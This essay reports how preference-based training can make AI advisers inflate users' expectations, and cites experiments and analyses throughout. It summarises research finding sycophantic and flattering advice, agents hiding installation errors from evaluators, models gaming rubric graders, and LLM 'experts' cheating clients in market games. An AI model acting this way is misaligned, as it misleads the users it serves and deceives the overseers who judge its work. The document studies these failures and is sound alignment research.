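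A task's position can change with the tools available. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tests models on calculating US tax returns from complete information, and the best models at the time got fewer than a third of the federal returns right. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same kind of task. GPT-6 with web search got 66% of returns entirely right and about 89% of the individual boxes. To a layperson, a return with one wrong box looks just like a correct one.

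The researchers then had GPT-6 turn the official forms and instructions into a program, and corrected the program against a separate set of completed returns. The corrected program calculated all 51 test returns correctly. A taxpayer with such a program could check the arithmetic immediately, but would still not know whether it had been wise to cash in the pension they were declaring.

People also don't always check advice when they could. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines how Reddit users handle legal advice from AI. A minority compared several models or asked other users. Most acted without reporting any check, though some may have checked without mentioning it. The paper concludes that users find the advice credible because of its form, not because they have checked it.

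### Approval in place of profit

Approval shapes a model's training much as profit shapes a mechanic's choices, which suggests a way to apply the mark-up model to assistants. This is an inference from the economics, not an experimental result.

An expert who can't be caught gives whichever treatment has the larger mark-up, as in the garage where changing the gasket pays better than changing the cooler. For an assistant trained on preference feedback, approval takes the place of the mark-up. Suppose raters like reassurance slightly more than warnings, and can't tell which users need a warning. A reassuring answer then scores better whether the problem is minor or major, so training favours reassurance in both cases.

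Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Imagine a request with only two possible answers, a reassurance and a warning, which the assistant gives equally often before training. If raters choose the reassurance in 60% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of about 0.41 points. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the best-scoring assistant has the odds

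$$\frac{P(\text{reassure})}{P(\text{warn})}=\frac{P_0(\text{reassure})}{P_0(\text{warn})}\times e^{(r_{\text{reassure}}-r_{\text{warn}})/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before training and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=1$, the assistant reassures 60% of users, the same share as the raters' votes. With $\beta=0.2$ it reassures 88%, and with $\beta=0.1$ it reassures 98%. Real training is messier, because the scores depend on many features of an answer and developers add other rewards.

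The argument applies only where raters can't recognise a serious case. Most people know that crushing chest pain is an emergency, so they would mark down an answer that made light of it. The bias could also run the other way. If a company tells its raters to reward caution, warnings will score higher than reassurance, and the assistant will overtreat by recommending care that users don't need.

Some evidence suggests that people can approve more of worse advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 participants each played an investor with set needs and discussed possible investments with an AI adviser. A financial expert had already scored how well each investment suited each investor. Participants who compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one were more satisfied with the extroverted one and trusted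 it more, although its advice led to worse choices. The study was small, and participants weren't investing their own money.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a randomised experiment with 285 US adults, also found that the style of AI financial advice affected how people judged it. Those who thought the advice was better tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more were more inclined to rely on it.

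However, people do not always act on advice they approve of. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding, while a third group got no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donation decisions did not differ between the groups. An assistant can therefore earn undeserved approval without doing harm if its users ignore its advice.

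### Where the comparison breaks down

The mechanic in the economists' model knows for certain what is wrong with the car and chooses to cheat. A language model may simply be mistaken, and it need not intend anything. Whether its errors come from ignorance or from a bias towards pleasing people makes no difference to the user with the blood clot, but it affects the remedy, since better medical knowledge can correct only the ignorance. The direction of the errors can help distinguish the two causes. A model that lacks knowledge should give false alarms as well as false reassurance, while the errors of a model trained towards reassurance should mostly be false reassurance.

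Users are poorly placed to tell honest error from deliberate deception. When Jones and colleagues asked students why their adviser had been wrong, those who had just watched it fail four times considered the two explanations about equally likely.

AI advice also differs from car repair in what it costs to provide. The mechanic saves money by fitting a gasket instead of a cooler, but an assistant can add another paragraph of warnings for almost nothing. This removes one motive for undertreatment and also a safeguard against overtreatment. In the model, an expert who is liable for failures and charges a uniform price avoids needless work because the work is expensive. If an assistant's maker were liable for missed illnesses, the assistant could send every user to a doctor at no cost to the maker, and the users and their doctors would bear the expense.

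An assistant also rarely sells the treatment it recommends, much like a doctor who earns nothing from the pharmacy. But its maker can still have an interest in the answer. Jain argues that a company that makes money from users' attention has a reason to make its chatbot sound confident, even when the chatbot should refer the user to a human. Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, reports a similar worry about financial products from Tim de Silva, one of Choukhmane's co-authors. According to Vereckey, the investment company Vanguard's products appeared in 6% of the model's answers, although fewer than 0.4% of prompts mentioned it. De Silva considers these recommendations reasonable but recognizes that companies may have an incentive to steer people towards certain products.

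### AI models in the role of the expert

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, as an AI expert into the market that Dulleck and colleagues had used in the laboratory. The group sizes and treatment costs were the same, and each market lasted one round.

When AI models played both sides, every client visited an expert in markets with liability and none did in markets without it. The clients had good reason to distrust experts in the market with no safeguards, where a model told to maximise its own earnings always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A model with no stated goal also tended strongly to cheat. When Erlei told the model to care only about fairness, or about the two players' total earnings, it became mostly honest.

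Erlei then had about 300 people play experts and about 300 others play clients. Most of the human experts were honest, but roughly 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four clients. Another 600 clients faced AI experts. Without safeguards, 66% of clients visited a human expert, but only 44% to 50% visited an AI one. The table shows how outcomes changed when AI experts replaced human ones, after Erlei adjusted for the mix of minor and major problems. Earnings are totals for a group of four.

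| | Neither safeguard | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' earnings | 4.5 lower | 4.6 lower | 3.3 lower |
| Experts' earnings | 1.2 higher | 0.5 higher | 6.6 higher |
| Market efficiency | 23 points lower | 27 points lower | No significant difference |

With no safeguards, four clients in the AI market earned about 3.6 points in total. They would have earned 6.4, or 1.6 each, if they had stayed out of it.

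Erlei gave these AI experts only the game's instructions, and gave other versions data from earlier markets. Under verifiability, a version with data on human trades set prices of 4 and 8, which give equal mark-ups on both treatments. These prices attracted as many clients as human experts did, but the model still gave every client the cheap treatment. If assistants behave similarly, making reassurance and warnings equally popular with raters would not be enough to produce honest advice.

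The comparison with humans is not entirely fair, because Erlei told the AI experts to care only about their own earnings and gave the human experts no such instruction. In a final experiment, human experts could delegate their decisions to the model and, in some versions, choose its goal. Most delegated, and the most popular goals were self-interest and maximising the total earnings of both sides.

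When experts could choose the AI's goal and clients could see it, 80% of clients visited an expert in the market without safeguards, compared with 66% when the goal was hidden. The average client's earnings rose from 1.7 to 2.9. The share of clients choosing a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%, while the share choosing one that maximised total earnings rose from 20% to 58%. Experts earned most, 1.9 each, when every AI was self-interested and clients did not know it. The disclosures in the experiment were always true, but Erlei warns that without regulation, clients would probably not believe such statements.

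In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the all-AI version with GPT-5.1. They simulated 600 one-round markets, and others in which the same players met for 16 rounds. In the one-round markets without safeguards, the model again always planned to cheat when it had a selfish goal or no stated goal.

The AI clients looked at prices but not at mark-ups. Under verifiability, experts with no stated goal charged an average of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. These prices made the cheap treatment more profitable, yet every client went to the experts. Self-interested experts charged 5 and 9, which removed the reason to cheat, but no client went to them. People who ask an AI to choose an expert for them might therefore get little protection from its knowledge of economics.

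Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most clients took part, but the cheating continued. Under verifiability, anonymous experts with no stated goal undertreated every client with a major problem, while students in the comparable laboratory market had undertreated 53%. The AI market achieved 9% of the possible gains, compared with 34% in the human market. In the market without safeguards, letting clients recognise experts from earlier rounds raised total income when experts had no stated goal but lowered it when they were self-interested. Instructing experts to care about fairness had a much larger effect. It cut undertreatment to about 2% in the anonymous market without safeguards, which then achieved 89% of the possible gains.

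These games are weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The models played "Player A" in an abstract game and were told to find a strategy, and chat assistants don't set prices. But the experiments show that the same model can cheat nearly everyone or almost no one depending on a sentence about its goal, so it matters what training rewards.

### Sound general advice about money

Choukhmane and colleagues found that AI advice about money was mostly sensible, though it should be one of the worst cases if training simply favoured whatever users like to hear. Around 40% of the people who wrote prompts had less than $10,000 in savings, while virtually all the simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice had more than that by the age of 30. Nearly all of these simulated people invested in the stock market, mainly through diversified funds, and reduced their share of stocks after 45. Gemini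 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

According to MIT Sloan, 76% of the model's answers discussed saving, although only 20% of users had mentioned it. This surprised Choukhmane, because developers don't design such systems to improve financial decisions, and the answers might have flattered users or confirmed their bad habits. De Silva's explanation is that many of the model's training texts contain the claim that people save too little. Another reason may be that most raters recognise "save more and diversify" as good advice. They know enough to judge the advice on that point, so sound answers can earn their approval.

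The advice was weaker where it had to fit someone's circumstances. After a job loss, the model told people to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. It relied on round numbers and rules of thumb, recommended drawing down retirement savings too slowly, and let portfolios drift as markets moved. A detailed prompt written by the researchers improved the spending advice but did not reduce the drift. Prompts from people who had never asked AI about money led to almost $100,000 less wealth at age 60 than prompts from experienced users.

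These results don't contradict Jain, who says chatbots are good on routine topics and least reliable on rare, complicated decisions. The simulation covered everyday saving and investing, and left out insurance, housing and debt management. It also assumed that people follow the advice year after year, which few may do.

Studies of other kinds of advice suggest something similar. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts assessed answers to people seeking help with their well-being. The study found that language models could give good advice and improve advice that others had written. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) ran three preregistered studies and found that models designed to correct financial misconceptions did so durably. Models told only to discuss a misconception did no better than people reflecting on their own, and undirected conversations could entrench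 the mistake.

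## How does a later harm drop out of the rating?

People who rate advice before following it can rate only the result they expect. An answer that makes them expect too much gets a higher rating, and training then rewards it as if it had led to a better result.

### True utility and foresight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give this problem a mathematical form. They divide events into a conversation and a later period in which the user acts on the advice or ignores it. The user's true utility covers only the later period. In simplified notation, it is

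$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{N}\gamma^{t}u_t$$

where $t$ counts the months since the conversation ended and $u_t$ is how well month $t$ goes for the user. $N$ is large enough for the results of the advice to appear. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later months count for less. A pleasant conversation adds to $U$ only if it leaves the user better off afterwards.

Foresight value is how good a person expects the results of advice to be, given what they believe when they rate it:

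$$F=\mathbb{E}_{b}[U]$$

Here $b$ stands for the person's beliefs at the end of the conversation. $F$ is the average of $U$ over everything the person thinks might happen, weighted by how likely each possibility seems to them.

If those beliefs are accurate, $F$ equals the utility that such users get on average, so a rating based on it is a good guide. But the beliefs come partly from the assistant's answer. Better advice raises both $F$ and $U$, while making the user more optimistic about the same advice raises only $F$. Liang and colleagues describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. The extra optimism does harm only if it leads the user to a worse decision. When the researchers trained shopping assistants on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell.

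Inflation is the part of the expected value that the facts don't support, so not all reassurance inflates expectations. If an assistant correctly explains that a symptom is almost never serious, the user's beliefs become more accurate and $F$ moves closer to the truth.

Even a careful user may lack the facts to predict how advice will turn out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that a judgement made during the conversation can mislead when the user discovers relevant circumstances only after acting on the advice. For example, someone may not learn that their pension plan has an unusual exit fee until they fill in the withdrawal form.

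### Reassurance or referral

Consider again the man with low iron. The assistant can reassure him and suggest tablets, or tell him to see a doctor who can look for internal bleeding. Reassurance feels worth 0.8 to him because it relieves his worry and takes no time. A referral feels worth 0.5. But 5% of people in his position have an illness that a doctor would catch early, and reassurance leads those people to a later loss of 20. The expected values are

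$$\text{reassurance: } 0.8-0.05\times 20=-0.2 \qquad \text{referral: } 0.5$$

The referral is better by 0.7. To predict what raters will choose, multiply the gap between the two values by a sensitivity, which measures how consistently people pick the answer they value more, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. With a sensitivity of 2, raters who overlook the later loss prefer reassurance with probability

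$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(0.8-0.5)}}\approx 0.65$$

Raters who weighed the expected loss would prefer it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(-0.2-0.5)}}\approx 0.20$$

The tastes of the two groups are identical. They differ only in whether they take the 5% into account.

Raters can make this mistake even if they give the risk some weight. Reassurance seems better to anyone who puts the risk below 1.5%, because 1.5% of 20 is 0.3, the same as its visible advantage. Raters who believe the risk is 1% prefer reassurance about 55% of the time. An answer that lowers the man's estimate of the risk from 5% to 1% can therefore win the comparison without improving his health.

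Impatience probably doesn't explain such a choice. If the loss comes nine months later, reassurance would be the better answer for the man only if he discounted the future by more than 12% a month.

Training magnifies this preference, according to the formula given earlier for the best-scoring assistant. With equal starting odds and a penalty strength of 0.2, the trained assistant reassures about 95% of such users. Of 1,000 men like this one, 50 have the illness, and about 48 of them find out late. Most of the reassured men would still be content a year later, since 19 in 20 were never ill. If the raters had weighed the expected loss, the assistant would have reassured about one man in a thousand.

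If the loss were 4 instead of 20, reassurance would be worth 0.6 on average, and raters who overlooked the loss would still pick the better answer. Ratings favour the wrong answer when the expected loss that raters overlook is larger than the advantage they can see.

### Why more raters don't correct the error

Raters often disagree for reasons unrelated to delayed harm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes an early version of OpenAI's method, reports that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some of this disagreement is noise, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, and collecting more ratings averages it out.

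Adding raters doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. In the example, a single rater picks reassurance, the wrong choice, 65% of the time. If 101 such raters judge independently and the majority decides, reassurance wins about 99.9% of the time.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. Even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns how good the system's behaviour looks to them, which can differ from how good it is.

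Adding a few better-informed raters may not help much. If one doctor joins a hundred laypeople, the doctor has one vote in 101. Ratings usually record only which answer each rater preferred, not how strongly, so the doctor's alarm counts no more than a layperson's slight preference for the friendlier answer.

### How selection makes the error worse

A simple way to use a reward model is to have the assistant write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose an answer's rating is the sum of its visible quality and the inflated expectation it creates, and that these two parts are independent. Each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

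The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77 on average. The sum of quality and inflation has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so the best rating among 16 answers averages about $1.77\times1.41\approx2.5$. Quality and inflation contribute equally, so the top-rated answer averages about 1.25 above the mean in each.

If each unit of inflation later costs the user $c$ units, the winner's true value averages

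$$1.25-1.25c=1.25(1-c)$$

The winner is worse than an answer picked at random if $c$ is greater than 1. The table shows what happens as the number of answers grows.

| Answers to choose from | Average rating of the winner | True value if inflation costs 0.5 per unit | True value if inflation costs 1.5 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 0.62 | −0.62 |
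| 64 | 3.31 | 0.83 | −0.83 |

The ratings are the same in both cases, so a developer who looks only at them can't tell whether selection is helping or hurting users.

Real answers are less tidy, since quality and inflation may be related. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general rule for choosing the best of $N$ answers. Give each answer a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score no higher. Selection changes the average level of any trait by

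$$N\times\text{Cov}\left(\text{trait},\ \text{rank}^{N-1}\right)$$

The covariance is positive when the trait tends to go with high $\text{rank}^{N-1}$. With 16 answers, an answer at rank 0.5 has a weight of about 0.00003, while one at rank 0.99 has a weight of 0.86. Selection therefore spreads whatever is common among the very highest-scoring answers, whether accuracy or false comfort.

The researchers tested this on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each factual question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing from more candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. These percentages are weak evidence of how often reward models favour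 harmful advice, but the experiment supports the idea that selection amplifies whichever tendency the scores already have.

Shapira and colleagues also show that raters' mild preference for pleasing answers doesn't always lead the reward model to favor them. Suppose a model can write ten reassuring answers and raters compare each with the same referral. Nine of them win 60% of the time, but the tenth is plainly reckless and wins only 2% of the time. The reward model's average depends on the logarithm of each answer's odds of winning, which is about 0.41 for each of the nine and −3.89 for the tenth. These add up to slightly less than zero, so the reassuring answers score lower on average than the referral. Raters' strong dislike of obvious danger can thus provide some protection, though delayed harm is seldom so obvious.

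### Users, hired raters and AI judges

Users have the most at stake and often know details no one else does, but they rate an answer while its effect on their beliefs is fresh. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent raters, because a user with a false belief would also be the one rating the answer that corrects it.

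Hired raters are less likely to share the user's misconception, but they don't experience the consequences of the advice. For a 2022 project, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who had to infer from the prompt what its writer wanted. During training, the team prioritized helpfulness. At first it also asked the contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. The contractors instead checked for narrower faults, such as violent content or language unsuitable for a customer assistant. They could still mark an answer as harmful advice, but most labels of this kind were too rare to show significant differences between models. OpenAI's instructions have probably changed since then, but a rater who reads one prompt still has to guess what the user will do next.

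AI judges have no stake in the outcome. Liang and colleagues compared one, Llama-3.1-70B, with human participants in ten shopping scenarios. Thirty people judged each scenario, and the model agreed with the majority every time. The researchers had also asked the model which shop's service was more satisfactory, so the agreement suggests that an AI judge can reproduce human judgments of satisfaction, including those that rest on a false expectation. The test was small, however, and the decisions were simple.

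A developer could ask an AI judge which answer would leave the user better off in a year. A judge with good medical knowledge might then recognise the 5% risk that laypeople miss. But if the judge overlooks a risk, none of its comparisons will account for it.

### Failing to foresee and failing to observe

The man with low iron can read all of the assistant's advice and still misjudge its consequences. Lang and colleagues study a different failure, where the evaluator can't see what the AI did. In their example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages, and a person judges its work from a log. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, either the agent never tried to install it or the installation failed and the agent hid the error. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough prefers this log to one that shows an error, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. In one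 simulated test, this happened even though the evaluator considered the two explanations equally likely.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than the best possible behaviour would. If the evaluator is too suspicious, the agent may fill the log with details the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the job. The researchers call this overjustification. They proved that when the same events always produce the same observations, an agent whose behaviour looks best but isn't must be doing at least one of the two.

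In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, co-author Scott Emmons illustrates both with memories of cleaning the house as a child. His example of deceptive inflation is sweeping dirt under the couch. His example of overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room, where his parents were trying to watch television, so that they would see him working.

In the economists' terms, an agent that passes off a failed installation as a success is overcharging. Verifiability is a natural remedy, since a complete log would show the failure. It wouldn't help the man with low iron, because nothing in the conversation was hidden from him. Liang and colleagues draw the same distinction between their model, in which the user's utility begins after the interaction, and Lang's, in which it ends with the interaction.

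The two failures occur together when an assistant claims a check it did not make, because the user can't see that the check is missing and expects a better result.

Developers might correct either error if they knew what the raters believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. Accounting for the evaluator's beliefs produced the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's objection to the suppression couldn't be inferred from the evaluator's choices. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relaxes the need to know the evaluator's beliefs exactly, but some ambiguity can remain.

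A similar limit applies when raters fail to foresee a harm. If they think the man has no chance of serious illness, the developer can't learn from their choices how bad they would consider a late diagnosis. To correct their ratings, the developer would need to know both the 5% risk and the size of the loss. A developer who knew both could instead write a rule that favours the referral.

### Can experts and written rubrics anticipate the harm?

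A doctor can tell without waiting nine months that a sixty-year-old man with unexplained low iron needs further tests. Developers can hire such experts as raters or have them write rubrics. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for explicit rules and oversight by models, which need not inherit the biases of human raters.

There is good evidence that experts can foresee many medical harms. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a test from 100 real cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and each action received three ratings. The scale covered the harm of taking a wrong action or leaving out a right one. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

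By this standard, following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Patients are especially unlikely to notice an omission, because they would have to know which test or referral was missing. The experts could notice omissions from the written advice alone, but they judged potential harm and did not follow what happened to patients.

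Experts agree less when they judge ordinary health conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall, 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals and 30% for criteria about seeking more context. Both kinds of criteria matter for delayed harm. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 95.5% agreement in Wu's study, which counted ratings up to two points apart as agreement.

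The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Better information might therefore help physicians agree, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The AI grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

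Training on a rubric creates another problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an AI judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. This resembles the calculation for the best of 16 answers, with the judge's bias in place of the user's inflated expectation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites early evidence that models write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. An assistant might similarly learn to satisfy the rubric by mentioning a doctor in a way that no worried reader would act on.

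Rubrics work best for harms that experts already know about and can recognise in a single answer, such as missed referrals, dangerous drug combinations and forgotten tax penalties.

Other harms depend on facts the user left out. A financial expert who reads an answer about pensions can't know from the conversation that the user's spouse is seriously ill. A rubric can reward the assistant for asking about the spouse's health, but only if the rubric's author thought of the question. When experts have no shared standard, as with the student who quarrelled with his sister, a rubric may record no more than its author's opinion.

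Some harms build up over many conversations. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out that even methods based on written principles generally judge answers in isolation. It warns of harms such as lost skills and emotional dependence, and cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first while their expertise gradually eroded. Each answer might have passed a rubric for accuracy and usefulness. An expert who reads one answer at a time also can't see small differences between groups, such as the wealth gap between people who follow the advice given in response to men's prompts and those who follow the advice given in response to women's.

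Experts also rely on other people's hindsight. Doctors know that low iron can signal a tumour because earlier doctors followed patients and recorded what was wrong with them. When people start using assistants for decisions that nobody has studied this way, experts may be no better than users at foreseeing the later harm.

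## Do users approve of advice that may harm them?

If people rate advice by the results they expect, they should approve of harmful advice until they experience its effects. Users of Anthropic's Claude assistant can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with the company. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used these ratings for a partial test, comparing the ratings of potentially harmful conversations with the average.

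### Conversations that could lead people astray

The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate, their value judgements stop being their own, or their actions no longer fit their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for these changes. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, confirming a user's belief in a government plot has severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, while regularly handing over important decisions to the assistant has moderate potential to distort the user's actions.

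The study measured how common such potential is in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. It also used a second sample of 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The table combines the two samples, using the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Moderate potential | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where the transcript showed signs of actual distortion |
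|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | Above average | Well below average |

Severe cases were rare, but at these rates an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was most common on subjects where users find advice hardest to check. It appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

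Claude rarely invented facts in these conversations. More often it agreed with the user's suspicions, sometimes treating ordinary coincidences as proof of stalking. In other conversations, it wrote many messages for the user to send to someone they were attracted to, and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

### Approval before and after regret

The ratings differed most between users who had adopted false beliefs and users who had acted on messages Claude wrote for them. Users in the first group told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes". Some then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and some lost money or friends. Most kept their false beliefs, and their ratings stayed above average.

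Users in the second group sent Claude's messages to partners, former partners or relatives, and often came back upset. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their approval was well below average. They had seen how the other person reacted before they rated the conversation, so their ratings included some hindsight. The message had become something like an experience good for them, while the false beliefs remained a credence good for the people who held them.

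We would expect this pattern if ratings follow foresight value, but it is partly a result of how the researchers identified the two groups. Regret was one of the main signs that a user's actions had gone against their values, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Thanks and excitement, which naturally accompany approval, were among the signs of a new false belief. The contrast is still good evidence that approval depends on which harms users have noticed, but it doesn't show which group was harmed more.

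Such signs were also very rare, appearing in 0.048% of the 1.5 million sampled conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, or about 720 and 270 conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower limits, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant. They analyzed each conversation separately, so they would also miss a user who complained in a new one.

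### How much the higher approval proves

Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. They may have liked the conversations for their warmth or detail, and might have liked them even more without the flattery. Each rating applied to the whole conversation, so it can't show which answer the user approved of. People often press the buttons because something went notably well or badly, so they may differ from other users.

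Timing could explain some of the difference. The share of rated interactions with a thumbs-up rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the same period. The researchers compared those conversations with the 14-month average. From June to October 2025, approval across all rated interactions was about 83%, three points above that average, so conversations from those months would have looked unusually popular even if users were indifferent to distortion. Timing can't explain the low approval from users who voiced regret, since signs of distorted actions also became more common.

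The classifier adds further uncertainty. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, and the approval figures depend on the line between mild and moderate. But the researchers found the same pattern of approval within every subject area, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether risky subjects became more popular as they became riskier. In months when mental health made up a larger share of the rated conversations, more of the mental health conversations had potential for distortion (a correlation of 0.92). This is weak evidence of what users want, because both figures rose during the year and any two rising figures will correlate.

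### What a reward model does with such answers

The researchers also tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended by inviting a distorting answer, such as one that would confirm a conspiracy theory or make a decision for the user. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus marked the ones that supported the distortion.

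The researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from a set of candidates, as in the best-of-16 calculation, and the share of distorting answers among the picked answers barely changed as the set grew. In terms of the rule Shapira and colleagues proved, distorting answers were about as common near the top of the ranking as elsewhere. This reward model would therefore neither have made the problem much worse nor removed it.

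The result is milder than the thumbs ratings suggest, perhaps because training for honesty offset some of the users' preference for agreement. Noise in Opus's marking may also have hidden a real effect. Sharma and colleagues found pairs of answers that gave the same advice but that Opus marked differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

One of their examples shows how harmless a "disempowering" answer can be. A tired user who has not eaten and has a report due at five o'clock asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat something immediately, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The first scored 0.838 on the reward model and the second −0.139. If these scores work as in the Bradley-Terry formula, people are predicted to prefer the first answer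 about 73% of the time, and many readers would probably prefer it too.

Human raters don't consistently prefer flattery either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public collections of raters' comparisons between answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

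### An experiment with flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed the missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, by giving people different answers at random. They first found that 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. The models also took the user's side in 51% of cases from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models included GPT-4o and others that are now old, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next.

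The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read an answer that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. One also varied whether the answer sounded warm or neutral, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot's flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

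The table shows how much the flattering answers changed participants' responses, compared with the critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
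| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to ask the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the chats about real conflicts, flattery made participants about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated the flattering chatbot's answers more highly. When asked to write to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

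Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author significantly changed how far the advice swayed people. Participants gave the same text lower ratings when they thought an AI had written it, but their scepticism about AI did little to protect them from being swayed.

The experiment supports part of the earlier example of the student who quarrelled with his sister. People who are told they are right tend to rate the advice highly and become less inclined to make peace. But the researchers measured intentions just after the conversation, not what participants later did or whether they were glad of it. Some participants who recalled a real conflict may have been right to stand firm. The imagined disputes are clearer because outside readers had already judged them, though those readers all came from one Reddit forum.

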